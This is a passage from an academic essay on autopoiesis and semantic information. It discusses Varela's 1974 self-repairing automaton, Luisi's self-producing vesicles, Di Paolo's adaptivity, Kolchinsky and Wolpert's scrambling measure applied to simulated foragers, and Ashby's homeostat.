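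Substrate can pass through a chain, but the catalyst and unbonded links can't. If a chain happens to close around a catalyst, substrate keeps coming in while the catalyst and the links it makes stay inside. Each link has a fixed chance of decaying at every step, so gaps sometimes open in the boundary. The catalyst goes on making links, and because the boundary has kept both the catalyst and the links inside, one may reach the gap in time to bond there and close it.

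Decay limits the size of such a ring. A chain needs about ten links to enclose any space, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that no ring lasted unless each link's chance of decaying was below about 1% per step. At 1%, a ring of ten links loses one about every ten steps, and a ring of thirty loses one about every three. A catalyst can make at most one link per step, and that link still has to reach the gap to repair the ring.

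If someone stops every process while the ring is closed, the arrangement doesn't change, but the paper then classes it as a crystal rather than an autopoietic system. On this view, the ring's shape doesn't make it self-producing.

The network doesn't make its own catalyst. Under the paper's test for autopoiesis, a part that the network doesn't make can still belong to it if the part is permanent and helps to make the others. This exception is generous, because a flame doesn't make its wick either, and that counted against the claim that a flame produces itself. The wick burns away while the catalyst is permanent, but it isn't obvious why that should favour the catalyst. The automaton's clearer advantage over the flame is that it makes its own boundary.

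The published rules were also incomplete. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm to write a new version and found significant discrepancies between it and the results printed with it. McMullin and Varela (1997) then recovered a missing rule, chain-based bond inhibition, only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the program. The rule stops free links near an existing chain from bonding with one another. Without it, the links inside the ring join up and get stuck, so too few remain free to fill gaps. With the rule restored, the new model formed and maintained boundaries. The 1974 results were probably genuine, but for more than twenty years nobody could have reproduced them from the paper alone.

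### Why a simulated membrane might not count

Chemicals in a flask react whether or not a chemist has described the reaction, but in a program nothing happens unless somebody has written a rule for it. The computer that runs the 1974 model contains no catalyst, only a stored value that marks a square as holding one. When the neighbouring squares have suitable values, the program stores another value that marks a link. No molecules meet, and the simulated membrane encloses no real catalyst. Searle made the same point with the example of a simulated fire, which doesn't burn anything down.

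Varela largely agreed, although he had helped to write the program. In *Patterns of Life*, which began as a lecture to researchers in artificial life, he says that no theory of life can be disembodied and that simulations are "a help, not a reconstitution". He also predicts that all functionalist approaches to life will fail. Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind, or is alive, depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of.

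A functionalist can reply by asking why the ring in the computer isn't alive, if the organisation is what counts and the program has it. The functionalist can quote the 1974 paper, in which Varela, Maturana and Uribe say that quite different components can realise the same organisation. To study autopoiesis, they replace physical space with "any space" and molecules with elements that have suitable properties, and they say that the phenomenology, meaning what the system does as a unit, is "unchanged in all cases". In 1997 Varela still wanted a description of life that made no essential reference to its materials.

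Varela can consistently say that a living thing must produce itself, whatever it is made of. A cell made of unfamiliar molecules would still have to make those molecules and hold them together. In the computer, nothing physical depends on the simulated ring. When a link decays, the memory that stored it is undamaged and holds a different value, and if the whole ring breaks up, the computer runs just as well. The programmer also sets the chance of decay, and if it is zero, the ring lasts as long as the program runs.

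The functionalist can answer that nothing inside the grid can change that number, just as no bacterium can change the laws of chemistry, so it should not matter that someone outside could. The stored values also physically affect one another through the processor. This is a serious reply, but anyone who accepts it and also thinks that self-production gives a system a stake in continuing must conclude that the simulated ring has such a stake, and that switching the program off ends it.

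The cognitive scientist Randall Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) examines a glider in autopoietic terms. A glider is a group of five live squares in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Every four steps the group returns to the same shape, one square further along a diagonal. It need not represent anything outside the grid, so it avoids the complaint that it is only an imitation. Other live squares can destroy it, but on an empty grid it goes on for ever without taking anything in. A bacterium dies without food. The 1974 ring is more like a bacterium in this respect than the glider is, because its own rules make it wear out.

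### Droplets that make their own surface

A droplet in a flask avoids the dispute about simulation, because its boundary encloses real chemicals. Luisi and Varela (1989) said that nobody had yet synthesised a chemical system that fully satisfied the definition of autopoiesis, and proposed that a reverse micelle could come close. Each molecule of a surfactant, such as soap, has one end that mixes with water and another that mixes with oil. If a little water is dispersed in oil, the surfactant molecules surround tiny drops of it, with the ends that mix with water pointing inwards. Each coated drop is a reverse micelle.

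Luisi's group reported a working version the following year. The surfactant was octanoate, the drops contained an alkali, and an ester dissolved in the oil supplied the raw material. At the surface of a drop, the alkali split the ester into octanoate and an alcohol, octanol, which both joined the coating. Since the amount of coating grew while the water stayed constant, the water divided into more and smaller drops. Varela later welcomed the group's work as a way of putting a minimal autopoietic system into operation.

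Pascale Bachmann, Luisi and Jacques Lang published a different version in 1992 using ordinary micelles, which are clusters of surfactant molecules in water with their water-loving ends facing out. They put an oily ester in contact with alkaline water, which slowly split the ester and released a surfactant, caprylate. Once there was enough caprylate to form micelles, the micelles took up more of the ester and greatly sped up the production of the surfactant they were made of.

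These droplets make more of their boundary, but unlike the links in the 1974 model, their parts don't wear out and need replacing. Luisi describes a minimal autopoietic unit whose boundary both forms and decays. A nutrient enters and turns into the surfactant that forms the boundary, and the surfactant later turns into waste and leaves. The chemistry can be quite simple. One of Luisi's examples uses vesicles, which are hollow spheres with a double-layered membrane, made in this case of a surfactant called oleate. Oleic anhydride, roughly two oleate molecules joined together, binds to the membrane, and water splits it into more oleate.

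The simplest way to write the balance is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = (g - d)\,S,$$

where *S* is the amount of surfactant in the membrane, *g* is the fraction gained each hour and *d* is the fraction lost. The vesicle grows if *g* is larger than *d*, shrinks if it is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Suppose that it gains and loses 5% an hour, and then the nutrient runs low and the gain falls to 4%. The membrane now shrinks by 1% an hour, and half of it will be gone in about 69 hours. At no point does the vesicle slow its losses or look for more nutrient. It was stable only because the chemist supplied the right amount.

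### Self-producing but not cognitive

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Uribe claimed that autopoiesis is sufficient for life, and Thompson reports that Maturana and Varela also thought it was necessary. Luisi came to disagree that it is sufficient. With the philosopher of science Michel Bitbol, he argued in *Autopoiesis with or without cognition* (2004) that a self-producing vesicle lacks even the lowest level of cognition, and so isn't alive.

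Bitbol and Luisi follow Maturana and Varela in using "cognition" to mean an interaction through which an organism and its environment define each other, rather than thinking or representing. Its most basic form is metabolism, in which an organism takes up and transforms the substances it normally uses. A higher form is a change in metabolism that lets the organism deal with an unfamiliar molecule. They compare these two forms with what the psychologist Jean Piaget called assimilation (fitting something new into an existing pattern) and accommodation (changing the pattern to fit it). For example, when *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose, it starts to make the proteins it needs to take in and split lactose. An oleate vesicle has no comparable network to reorganise, and it takes up oleic anhydride because the molecule is greasy and sticks to the membrane.

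Paul Bourgine and John Stewart also separated self-production from cognition in 2004, but they defined cognition differently. They call a system cognitive if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a specific way, so as to satisfy a condition for its viability. A micelle has no sensory inputs, so it isn't cognitive by this definition either. But a system could be cognitive without making any of its own parts, and they reserve the word "living" for systems that are both self-producing and cognitive. A robot without a metabolism could therefore be cognitive by their definition, but not by Bitbol and Luisi's, because they hold that the lowest level of cognition is metabolism itself.

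Their disagreement is partly about how to define autopoiesis. Bourgine (2010), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, defines an autopoietic system as one that also regulates the boundary conditions it needs to keep existing. The oleate vesicle has a boundary but doesn't regulate the conditions it depends on, so it arguably isn't autopoietic by this definition. Someone can therefore keep the claim that autopoiesis is enough for life by adding requirements to the definition.

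Movement towards a chemical wouldn't be enough to show that the chemical means something to a vesicle. In 2025 a group in Barcelona led by Giuseppe Battaglia reported lipid vesicles that travel towards glucose or urea. Each has an enzyme inside and protein pores in its membrane, and the enzyme's reaction drives the movement. The vesicles don't use the glucose to build or repair themselves, and they would be no worse off without it. Their movement resembles a bacterium's chemotaxis, but they have no metabolism like a bacterium's. Luisi's vesicles do make their own membrane, but they don't steer towards what they need.

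### Alive or dead, better or worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo made the most influential amendment to Varela's theory in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). He accepts that self-production gives a system a norm, but argues that it can't give the system a world in which things are better or worse, which is what Varela and Weber wanted from it.

A system either has an autopoietic organisation or doesn't. The shrinking vesicle satisfies the definition as well with half its membrane gone as it did at full size, and stops satisfying it only when it breaks up. The definition therefore distinguishes events that destroy the system from events that don't, but it doesn't distinguish among the events the system survives. A living cell responds very differently to some of these. *Azospirillum* swims away when its energy production starts to fall, long before it is about to starve. If only destruction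 were bad, a falling energy supply would not be bad until the cell died, when it would be too late to act.

Di Paolo concludes that sense-making also needs adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least near the limits of its viability, distinguish changes that are taking it towards a limit from changes that are taking it away, and it slows or reverses the dangerous ones before it reaches the limit. The direction of change therefore matters as well as the present state. If two cells have the same amount of energy, the one whose supply is falling has more reason to move.

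Heylighen and Busseniers (2022), in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, argue that closed, self-maintaining networks of reactions tend to organise themselves, but that in a variable environment they must also be resilient, or able to recover from disturbances. Di Paolo's condition requires more than resilience. Bittorio recovers from a single hit without registering that anything has gone wrong, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A thick-walled vesicle might survive longer than a thin-walled one without doing anything differently as it shrinks.

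The repair of the 1974 membrane is a harder case. Varela credits the ring with a degree of self-regulation. Under the model's rules, the catalyst makes links whenever it has room and substrate, and a link fills a gap in the boundary if it happens to drift there. The catalyst doesn't work faster when there is a gap, and no other process in the model responds to whether the boundary is getting weaker. By Di Paolo's standard, this is probably maintenance without adaptivity.

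Bich and Arnellos agree that the original theory of autopoiesis left adaptive interaction undeveloped, though they think the theory is mostly compatible with later work on adaptive interaction. If Di Paolo is right, however, enactivists can't infer sense-making from the bare definition of autopoiesis, the way Thompson did in his 2004 summary. The second step of the four-step argument must require a system that is precarious, produces itself and regulates itself with respect to its own survival.

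### Does registering a danger make it matter?

Di Paolo adds a scale of better and worse, but he may not explain why either end of it matters. Suppose a chemist gives Luisi's vesicle one more reaction, which speeds up the production of surfactant whenever the membrane gets thin, and the vesicle makes whatever that reaction requires. The vesicle now counteracts its own decline and lasts longer. But Villalobos and Ward's objection still applies. If survival didn't matter to the vesicle before, it is hard to see how an extra loop of causes could make it matter.

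Di Paolo's best reply is that he meant the norm to come from precarious self-production, and adaptivity to explain how that norm can affect what the system does. The chemist could already tell a growing vesicle from a shrinking one, but the vesicle responds to that difference only after the chemist's addition. That is a good reason to say that "better" and "worse" describe differences the vesicle itself responds to. But a thermostat also responds to the cold, so Di Paolo still needs a separate argument that continuation is a norm.

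Another objection is that something can harm an organism that doesn't register it, as when a sleeper breathes carbon monoxide. Di Paolo could reply that the gas matters because the sleeper is adaptive in many other respects, and that adaptivity needn't cover every threat. That seems right, but it loosens the connection he wanted, because a change can then be bad for an organism without the organism making any sense of it. Adaptivity is then required of the organism as a whole, but not with respect to each thing that matters to it.

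The best-known example of sense-making, *E. coli* swimming towards sugar, also fits the definition badly. The bacterium's main chemotaxis receptors don't detect how close the cell is to death, though energy taxis comes nearer to doing so. Its response to starvation illustrates adaptivity better. When *E. coli* runs short of amino acids, it makes a signalling molecule that cuts back the energy-intensive production of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

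Adaptivity helps explain how a cell can make mistakes, which self-production alone left unclear. If a cell has a process whose job is to distinguish decline from recovery, that process can respond as though things were improving when they are getting worse. A poison might raise the level of the substance that normally indicates a good energy supply, so the cell stays where it is and dies. It is natural to say that the cell has got its own condition wrong. But we still need to explain what gives the process that job. Millikan would say that the process has it because of what it did for the cell's ancestors. An enactivist has to find the job in what the process contributes to the cell now, and on this occasion it is helping to kill the cell. The enactivist can appeal to what the process usually does in cells like this one, but then has to say which other cells and circumstances count.

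Even if an account of that kind succeeded, the process would be about the cell's energy supply and not the sugar outside, so the mistake would still be about something inside the cell. Finding a state that varies with a difference in the surroundings doesn't show that the difference helps to keep the system going. To show that, one would have to break the connection between the two, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the system died sooner.

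## A simulated forager and a measure of which information keeps it going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use that test to define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that causally helps the system keep existing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition of semantic information that depends only on what a system does in its present surroundings. They considered two alternatives. The first measures information by its value for reaching a goal, as when an economist calculates what a tip about tomorrow's share prices is worth to a trader. But someone has to assign the trader a goal, so the tip has its meaning for whoever assigned the goal. The second relies on functions that arose through selection. This avoids the need for an assigned goal but requires a history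 of selection, which a protocell or an organism designed in a laboratory may lack. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, a bacterium that lightning assembled from scratch could have semantic information at once, as Varela's view also implies. But unlike Varela, they don't require the system to produce itself.

### Scrambling the connection

To apply the definition, a researcher has to specify

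- the system *X* and its environment *Y*;
- a time span *τ*;
- a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of system state and environment state at time 0;
- a viability function *V*, which measures how far the system still exists at time *τ*.

For viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = -H(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at time *τ*. The entropy *H* is Shannon's uncertainty, applied here to the system itself. It is low if the system is almost certainly in one of a few states, and high if it could be in any of a vast number. By one estimate they cite, only one in 2<sup>46,000,000</sup> of the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell is a living cell. So if the cell could be in almost any arrangement, it is almost certainly dead.

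Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, because a system that is certain to be dead can also have low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so *V* needn't change if one turns into the other. The probability that the system is still in a viable state would be a more natural measure, but nobody can list the viable states of an *E. coli* cell.

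The researcher now runs the system twice. The first run begins from the actual starting distribution. For the second, every system state and every environment state is as common as before, but chance decides which goes with which. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. Scrambling moves the birds to random surroundings. Their memories are intact but no longer match the hiding places, so more birds starve within the year. The *value of information* is the viability that scrambling destroys:

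$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p_{X_\tau}) = H(\hat p_{X_\tau}) - H(p_{X_\tau}).$$

Here *p*<sub>Xτ</sub> is the distribution of the system's states at time *τ* after the ordinary start, and the same symbol with a hat is the distribution after the scrambled start. A positive value means the information helped the system persist, and a negative value means it did harm.

The value doesn't show which part of the information helped. Suppose an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore add partial scrambles. A rule *φ* sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system keeps its information about which group it is dealing with but loses any information about differences within the group. The *amount of semantic information*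 is the least information that can remain without any change in viability:

$$\mathcal S = \min_{\varphi}\, I_\varphi(X_0;Y_0) \quad \text{such that} \quad V(\hat p^{\,\varphi}_{X_\tau}) = V(p_{X_\tau}).$$

*I*<sub>φ</sub>(*X*<sub>0</sub>;*Y*<sub>0</sub>) is the mutual information between system and environment that remains at time 0 after scrambling by rule *φ*. The hatted *p* with a *φ* is the resulting distribution at time *τ*. The animal with 1,001 bits has one bit of semantic information.

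These formulas apply to information a system has at the start, as the birds do. A second version covers information that arrives over time, as when a bacterium senses its surroundings while swimming. It uses transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state reduces our uncertainty about the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. The researcher leaves the initial conditions unchanged and scrambles the flow of information from the environment to the system at every step.

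### Five places and one meal

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the first version with a simulated agent that lives on a line of five places. The food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with the food's exact location stored as its target, so it has log2 5 = 2.32 bits of information. At each step it moves towards its stored target, and it eats if it is within one place of the food. It dies after five steps without a meal, and the time span is also five steps.

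From place 3 the agent can eat food at places 2, 3 or 4 immediately. It needs to know whether the food is at place 1, at place 5 or somewhere in between, but it makes no difference where in between. The best partial scramble therefore puts places 2, 3 and 4 in one group, which leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The remaining information is

$$-\tfrac{2}{5}\log_2\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2\tfrac{3}{5} = 0.93 + 0.44 = 1.37 \text{ bits},$$

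or about 59% of what the agent started with.

Scrambling everything lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. The size of that loss depends mostly on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's choice to give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, which they did because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. An agent with a random target goes hungry if the food is at one end and the target isn't on that side. This happens in 2/5 × 3/5 = 24% of cases, and 24% of 100 bits is 24 bits. The exact figure also depends on other details, such as food that sometimes spoils. If they had chosen 1,000 bits, the loss would have been about ten times as large, but the semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits.

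That amount depends on how the agent uses its information. This agent relies on 1.37 bits, but in the same surroundings, an agent that went left when the food was at place 1 and right otherwise would also always eat, and it would need only 0.72 bits.

In a variant of the model, the agent has the same perfect information but moves away from the food. The amount of semantic information is again 1.37 bits, but its value is now −13.7 bits, because the agent would survive longer without the information.

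LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, found the same thing with two simple controllers. Each one detects whether a challenge is a 0 or a 1, stores the result and uses it to choose a response, and it succeeds if the response matches the challenge. The sensor makes an error 10% of the time, the memory 5% and the actuator 10%. One controller responds with the stored value and succeeds 79% of the time. The other responds with the opposite value and succeeds 21% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yet the same amount of information passes through each stage in both.

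LuValle and colleagues also prove that a controller needs information if the challenge is unpredictable and can't affect the response by any other route. A controller that succeeds 79% of the time, for instance, must pass at least a quarter of a bit through each stage. But counting the bits doesn't show whether a system is saving or destroying itself. That requires a standard of success, which the researchers supplied in this experiment.

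### A forager with a fuel tank

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), including Kolchinsky, applied the idea to a forager that moves in two dimensions. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime instead of low entropy.

The forager travels in a straight line at constant speed through a square with about 1,000 pieces of food, which appear and spoil at random. It starts with half a tank of fuel, burns it steadily, and dies when the tank is empty. Each piece of food fills a tenth of the tank. The forager collects any food within a distance of 1 and detects food up to a distance of 4. When it detects a piece, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction until it collects something.

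The researchers added noise to the forager's sense of direction. At a noise level *η*, between 0 and 1, the forager could set off at any angle up to 180° × *η* to either side of the food. One detection then gives it log2(1/*η*) bits, so halving the largest possible error adds one bit. The researchers simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

As the noise increased, the expected lifetime hardly changed at first and then fell steeply. The turning point depends on two distances. A forager that sets off at an angle *θ* to food at distance *R* will pass it at a distance of *R* sin *θ*, and will still collect it if that is no more than the collecting distance *r*. The largest noise setting at which it never misses is therefore

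$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}.$$

With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, the forager can be up to 14.5° off course and still reach its food. This puts *η*<sub>c</sub> at about 0.08, or 3.6 bits per detection. With fewer bits the forager sometimes misses the food, and more bits add very little to its lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold. An additional bit extends the forager's lifetime most when it is close to this threshold.

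The forager's speed changed how long it lived but not the threshold. Three other ways of searching for food, including a random walk, also left the threshold unchanged. A forager with no sense of direction still runs into some food. By the researchers' formula, at the speed used in the main simulations, it lives on average 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. Its half-full tank alone would last only half as long as a full one.

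Above the threshold, a small error never makes the forager miss a meal, but it makes its path slightly longer. The paper's formula implies that this shortens its lifetime by at most about 4%. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss at all, so strictly speaking every bit matters to this forager. Specifying a direction perfectly would take infinitely many bits, so the amount of semantic information would be infinite. To get a finite answer, someone has to decide how large a loss to ignore. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which applies the measure to a computer model of bacterial chemotaxis, requires only that scrambling doesn't *significantly* reduce viability.

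Simulated bacteria don't need all the information they can get either. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk in which the engineer Maurizio Magarini said that cells in chemotaxis models can survive as well as possible without maximising mutual information.

The forager's parts don't wear out, and it doesn't make any of them itself. So the model shows how survival can depend on information, but it doesn't test whether self-production matters. An experiment with real chemistry might come closer. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe a proposal to put molecules that copy themselves into a flow reactor and vary the light. Weak green light would favour some kinds of molecule, and strong orange light would favour others. If the light changes in a partly predictable way, the present mix of molecules carries information about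 how it will change next. According to the theory, this can increase production in proportion to the information.

### Rocks, hurricanes, salt and robots

Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend their definition to apply to any physical system. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will crumble within a year as if we had left them alone. If we swap hurricanes between parts of the warm summer Caribbean, they will be much the same an hour later. Information therefore has little value for either, even though a hurricane, like a bacterium, depends on a constant flow of energy. It also has little value for a thermostat. If we scrambled the link between room temperature and the metal strip for a whole winter, the house would be uncomfortable, but the thermostat would be undamaged.

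So far these results agree with Varela. But suppose we have a collection of lumps, half of them rock salt in dry caves and half quartz in streams. Whether a lump is salt or quartz gives one bit of information about whether its surroundings are wet. If we scramble the lumps, half of the salt ends up in streams and dissolves. By the first version of the measure, the lumps therefore have one bit of semantic information, although salt doesn't detect or do anything and just lasts longer where it is dry.

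The second version avoids this result. As long as nobody moves the salt, it is always dry, so there is no flow of information to scramble. That makes the second version a better guide to whether a difference matters to a system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a high score is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

For a robot, the answer depends on how we define viability. If we scramble a robot vacuum cleaner's information about where its charger is, its battery will go flat. The robot is then nearly as orderly as it was with a full battery, so it has lost almost no viability if viability means low entropy, but a great deal if it means the time until the battery runs out. Sowinski and colleagues used the second definition for the simulated forager, which is a robot of this kind.

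The University of Rochester's *How do living things use meaningful information to survive?*, an article about the forager study, contrasts smartphones with birds, whose use of information is closely tied to their own preservation. Most of what a phone stores does nothing to preserve the phone. But a phone that shows the wrong battery level will run flat more often, so even a phone has a little semantic information by the second standard.

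### The observer's choices

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that viability is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues, who again include Kolchinsky, say that it emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. Perhaps they mean that a scientist chooses the viability function and the dynamics then determine its value. But the same is true of a trader's profit, since the market determines its size once somebody has decided that profit is what counts.

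Kolchinsky and Wolpert have better replies. A viability function has to be defined for any physical system, whereas people usually tailor a utility function to one situation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also argue that almost any goal requires the system to exist, but this again makes existence a precondition of other goals and not a goal itself. The *E. coli* cells that burst under stress are a problem for the measure too. They would have lasted longer without the stress signal, so the measure gives the signal negative value, even though selection favours the response.

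Their most promising suggestion is to derive viability from the system's own dynamics, for example by finding states that it can't leave. An empty tank is such a state for the forager, and we can discover this without assuming that starvation is bad. But a rock that has turned to dust doesn't recover either, so finding a state that a system can't leave doesn't show that reaching it is bad for anything.

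People adapt the viability function to their purposes. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition of semantic information to include information that a system needs to achieve a goal, and uses the capacity of a communication channel as the measure of viability. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests that viability might be the work a system expends or its change in a resource such as carbon. These may be good choices for the problems at hand, but a standard that an engineer picks is not the system's own, just as a thermostat's target temperature is not the thermostat's own.

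The value of information also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Information has little value for the thermostat alone, but if the system is the whole house, scrambling the thermostat's signal could lead to burst pipes in winter. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) treats an entire biosphere as the system. Its daisies help to regulate the temperature of an imaginary planet, and they have a semantic threshold like the forager's. Bateson would accept a boundary drawn this widely, but Varela would not, because he requires the system to make its own boundary.

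Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we could choose the boundary, time span and starting distribution more objectively by finding those that maximise semantic information, which might even identify agents automatically. They leave open which of their quantities to maximise. Maximising the value of information would favour harsh surroundings. If food in the five-place world is only ever at places 1 and 5, for example, a random target is fatal half the time instead of 24% of the time, so the value of information is about 50 bits, even if the agent never lives in such a place. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the resulting distribution as the one the system is "best fit for", but an agent's fitness for surroundings it never encounters doesn't show what matters to it where it lives.

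The results are still not arbitrary, because two researchers who make the same choices should get the same answer, and scrambling can show that either of them is wrong about what a system depends on. LuValle and colleagues, who also leave the boundary and time span to the experimenter, suggest checking whether a result holds across all the plausible boundaries. A result for a bacterium probably would, because a bacterium builds its own membrane and dies under fairly definite conditions.

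But in that case, the bacterium's organisation makes the boundary and the standard of viability its own, and the calculation assumes both. An enactivist can use the measure to identify which differences affect a cell's survival, but not as independent evidence that survival is a norm for the cell.

### What the information is about

Gene frequencies carry information about a species' evolutionary past, but as *Biological Information* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't imply that any cell uses it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure leaves such information out unless it affects survival, which is an advance on counting bits. Using the measure to explain what a state is about is harder.

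They define the *semantic content* of a system state as the probabilities of the environment states, given that system state, after the best partial scramble. If the five-place agent's target is place 1, the content is that the food is certainly at place 1. If the target is place 3, the content is that the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third each. This describes the differences the agent relies on well, but a list of probabilities isn't true or false about where the food is on a particular occasion.

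Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value. That doesn't seem right for the agent that runs away from its food, because its target is exactly where the food is and only its response is wrong.

They also define a measure for single cases, which looks more promising. The sensor from the beginning indicates the right one of five places 80% of the time and each wrong place 5% of the time. If survival depends on the exact place, a correct reading scores log2(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits, because it raises the probability of the true place from 0.2 to 0.8. A wrong reading lowers that probability to 0.05 and scores −2 bits. A negative score therefore identifies a misleading reading, whatever the animal does in response.

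It doesn't solve the disjunction problem, though. If flies and lead pellets both set off the frog's signal, the signal makes both more likely. Both then get a positive number, so the pellet doesn't count as an error.

The measure also does not settle the case of methyl-aspartate. If an *E. coli* cell is in a gradient of this chemical with no food nearby, scrambling its information about the gradient does not make it less likely to survive, so by this measure that information is not semantic. The measure usefully separates what attracts a cell from what keeps it alive, but it does not determine what the cell's state is about.

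Others start from how a system interprets a signal. In *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), meaning depends on the agent's internal model of its surroundings, and that model may be wrong. An agent whose model rules out two zeros in a row will misread a source that produces them. The paper measures this error by comparing the model's probabilities with the real ones. This explains mistakes clearly, but the agent needn't have anything at stake in them. *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* argues that an outside signal gets its meaning when a system uses something internal to interpret it, most simply by comparing the two. *E. coli* does this, but so does a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with its setting.

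## Robots that regulate, feed or repair themselves

A thermostat wired backwards keeps heating a hot house. In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine that could correct this kind of fault by changing its own connections. Engineers have since built robots that digest food and robots that take in parts from other robots. All of these machines come closer than the thermostat to having something of their own to lose, but people still supply much that a bacterium supplies for itself.

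### A machine that searches for stability

Ashby's homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each magnet's position controls a current to the other three units, and the currents from those units push the magnet to one side or the other. With some settings, the magnets drift back to the centre after a push. With other settings, they drive one another further out until they reach the ends of their range.

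A stripped-down version with two units shows why:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + ay, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + bx.$$

Here *x* and *y* are the distances of the two magnets from the centre, and *a* and *b* are how strongly each acts on the other. Either magnet alone would return to the centre, but together they return only if *ab* is less than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 2, a small disturbance soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 every unit of time. If we reverse one of the currents, *ab* becomes −4, and the magnets swing back and forth but settle at the centre.

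Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch from a telephone exchange, with 25 positions. When a magnet goes past a fixed limit, its switch moves to the next position, which changes how the incoming current acts on that magnet. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers, so the next position isn't especially likely to help. If the magnet is still past the limit a few seconds later, the switch moves again. The four switches have 25<sup>4</sup> = 390,625 combinations, and the search ends when the machine reaches one that keeps all four magnets within their limits.

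He called this ability ultrastability. In one demonstration he joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine found settings that made it stable again, although he had not designed it to deal with the fibre.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, credit Ashby with an early proof that behaviour can look intelligent without an equally intelligent mechanism behind it. They also quote the cognitive scientist David Kirsh's objection that a system that detects a failure may still have too little information to choose the repair, because the same failure can need a different repair each time. The homeostat doesn't need this information because it tries settings at random, but in a large machine this would take far too long. If each unit had an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all of them had to do so at once, four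 units would need 16 tries on average and a hundred would need about 10<sup>30</sup>. Ashby thought animals avoid this problem by adapting in partly separate pieces and keeping the pieces that already work.

The limits are a bigger problem for the view that the homeostat has norms of its own. For animals, Ashby had in mind limits on quantities such as blood sugar, and an animal that goes too far past them dies. In the homeostat, he chose the limit at which the switch would act. Reaching the end of its range does not damage a magnet, and if he had set the limit further out, the magnets would have swung further before the switch acted, without harming the machine.

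Froese and Ziemke illustrate the problem with a robot that Bourgine and Stewart imagined, which their definition counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving around on a table without falling off. If the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, it would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing the middle makes no difference to the robot. Falling off is more plausibly bad for the robot, since the fall might break it, but the definition treats both rules alike.

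The homeostat also protects only its magnets' positions. If a relay that works the switches burns out, no other relay replaces it. Froese and Ziemke contrast this with autopoiesis, in which the system keeps its own organisation steady, including the parts that do the regulating.

### A robot whose light sensors change places

People who wear goggles that swap left and right reach the wrong way at first, but after long practice many of them can get around again. Evolution can't have prepared them for the goggles. In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor used Ashby's theory to explain their recovery. He proposed that the goggles destabilise systems in the body, which then keep changing until they are stable again. Di Paolo tested this idea on a simulated robot in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000).

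The robot has a light sensor on each side, a pair of motors and a small network of artificial neurons. Each neuron has a range in which its firing rate is supposed to stay. While it stays there, the connections leading into it don't change. When it fires too much or too little, they start to change according to a fixed rule. Apart from a factor that keeps the connections from growing without limit, one of Di Paolo's rules was

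$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\, p_j\, z_i z_j.$$

Here *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, *z*<sub>i</sub> and *z*<sub>j</sub> are their firing rates, and *η*<sub>ij</sub> sets the speed and direction of the change. The term *p*<sub>j</sub> is zero while neuron *j* is within its range, and moves away from zero as the neuron leaves that range. Unlike the homeostat's switches, the rule isn't random, but it too stops acting once the neuron is back within its range.

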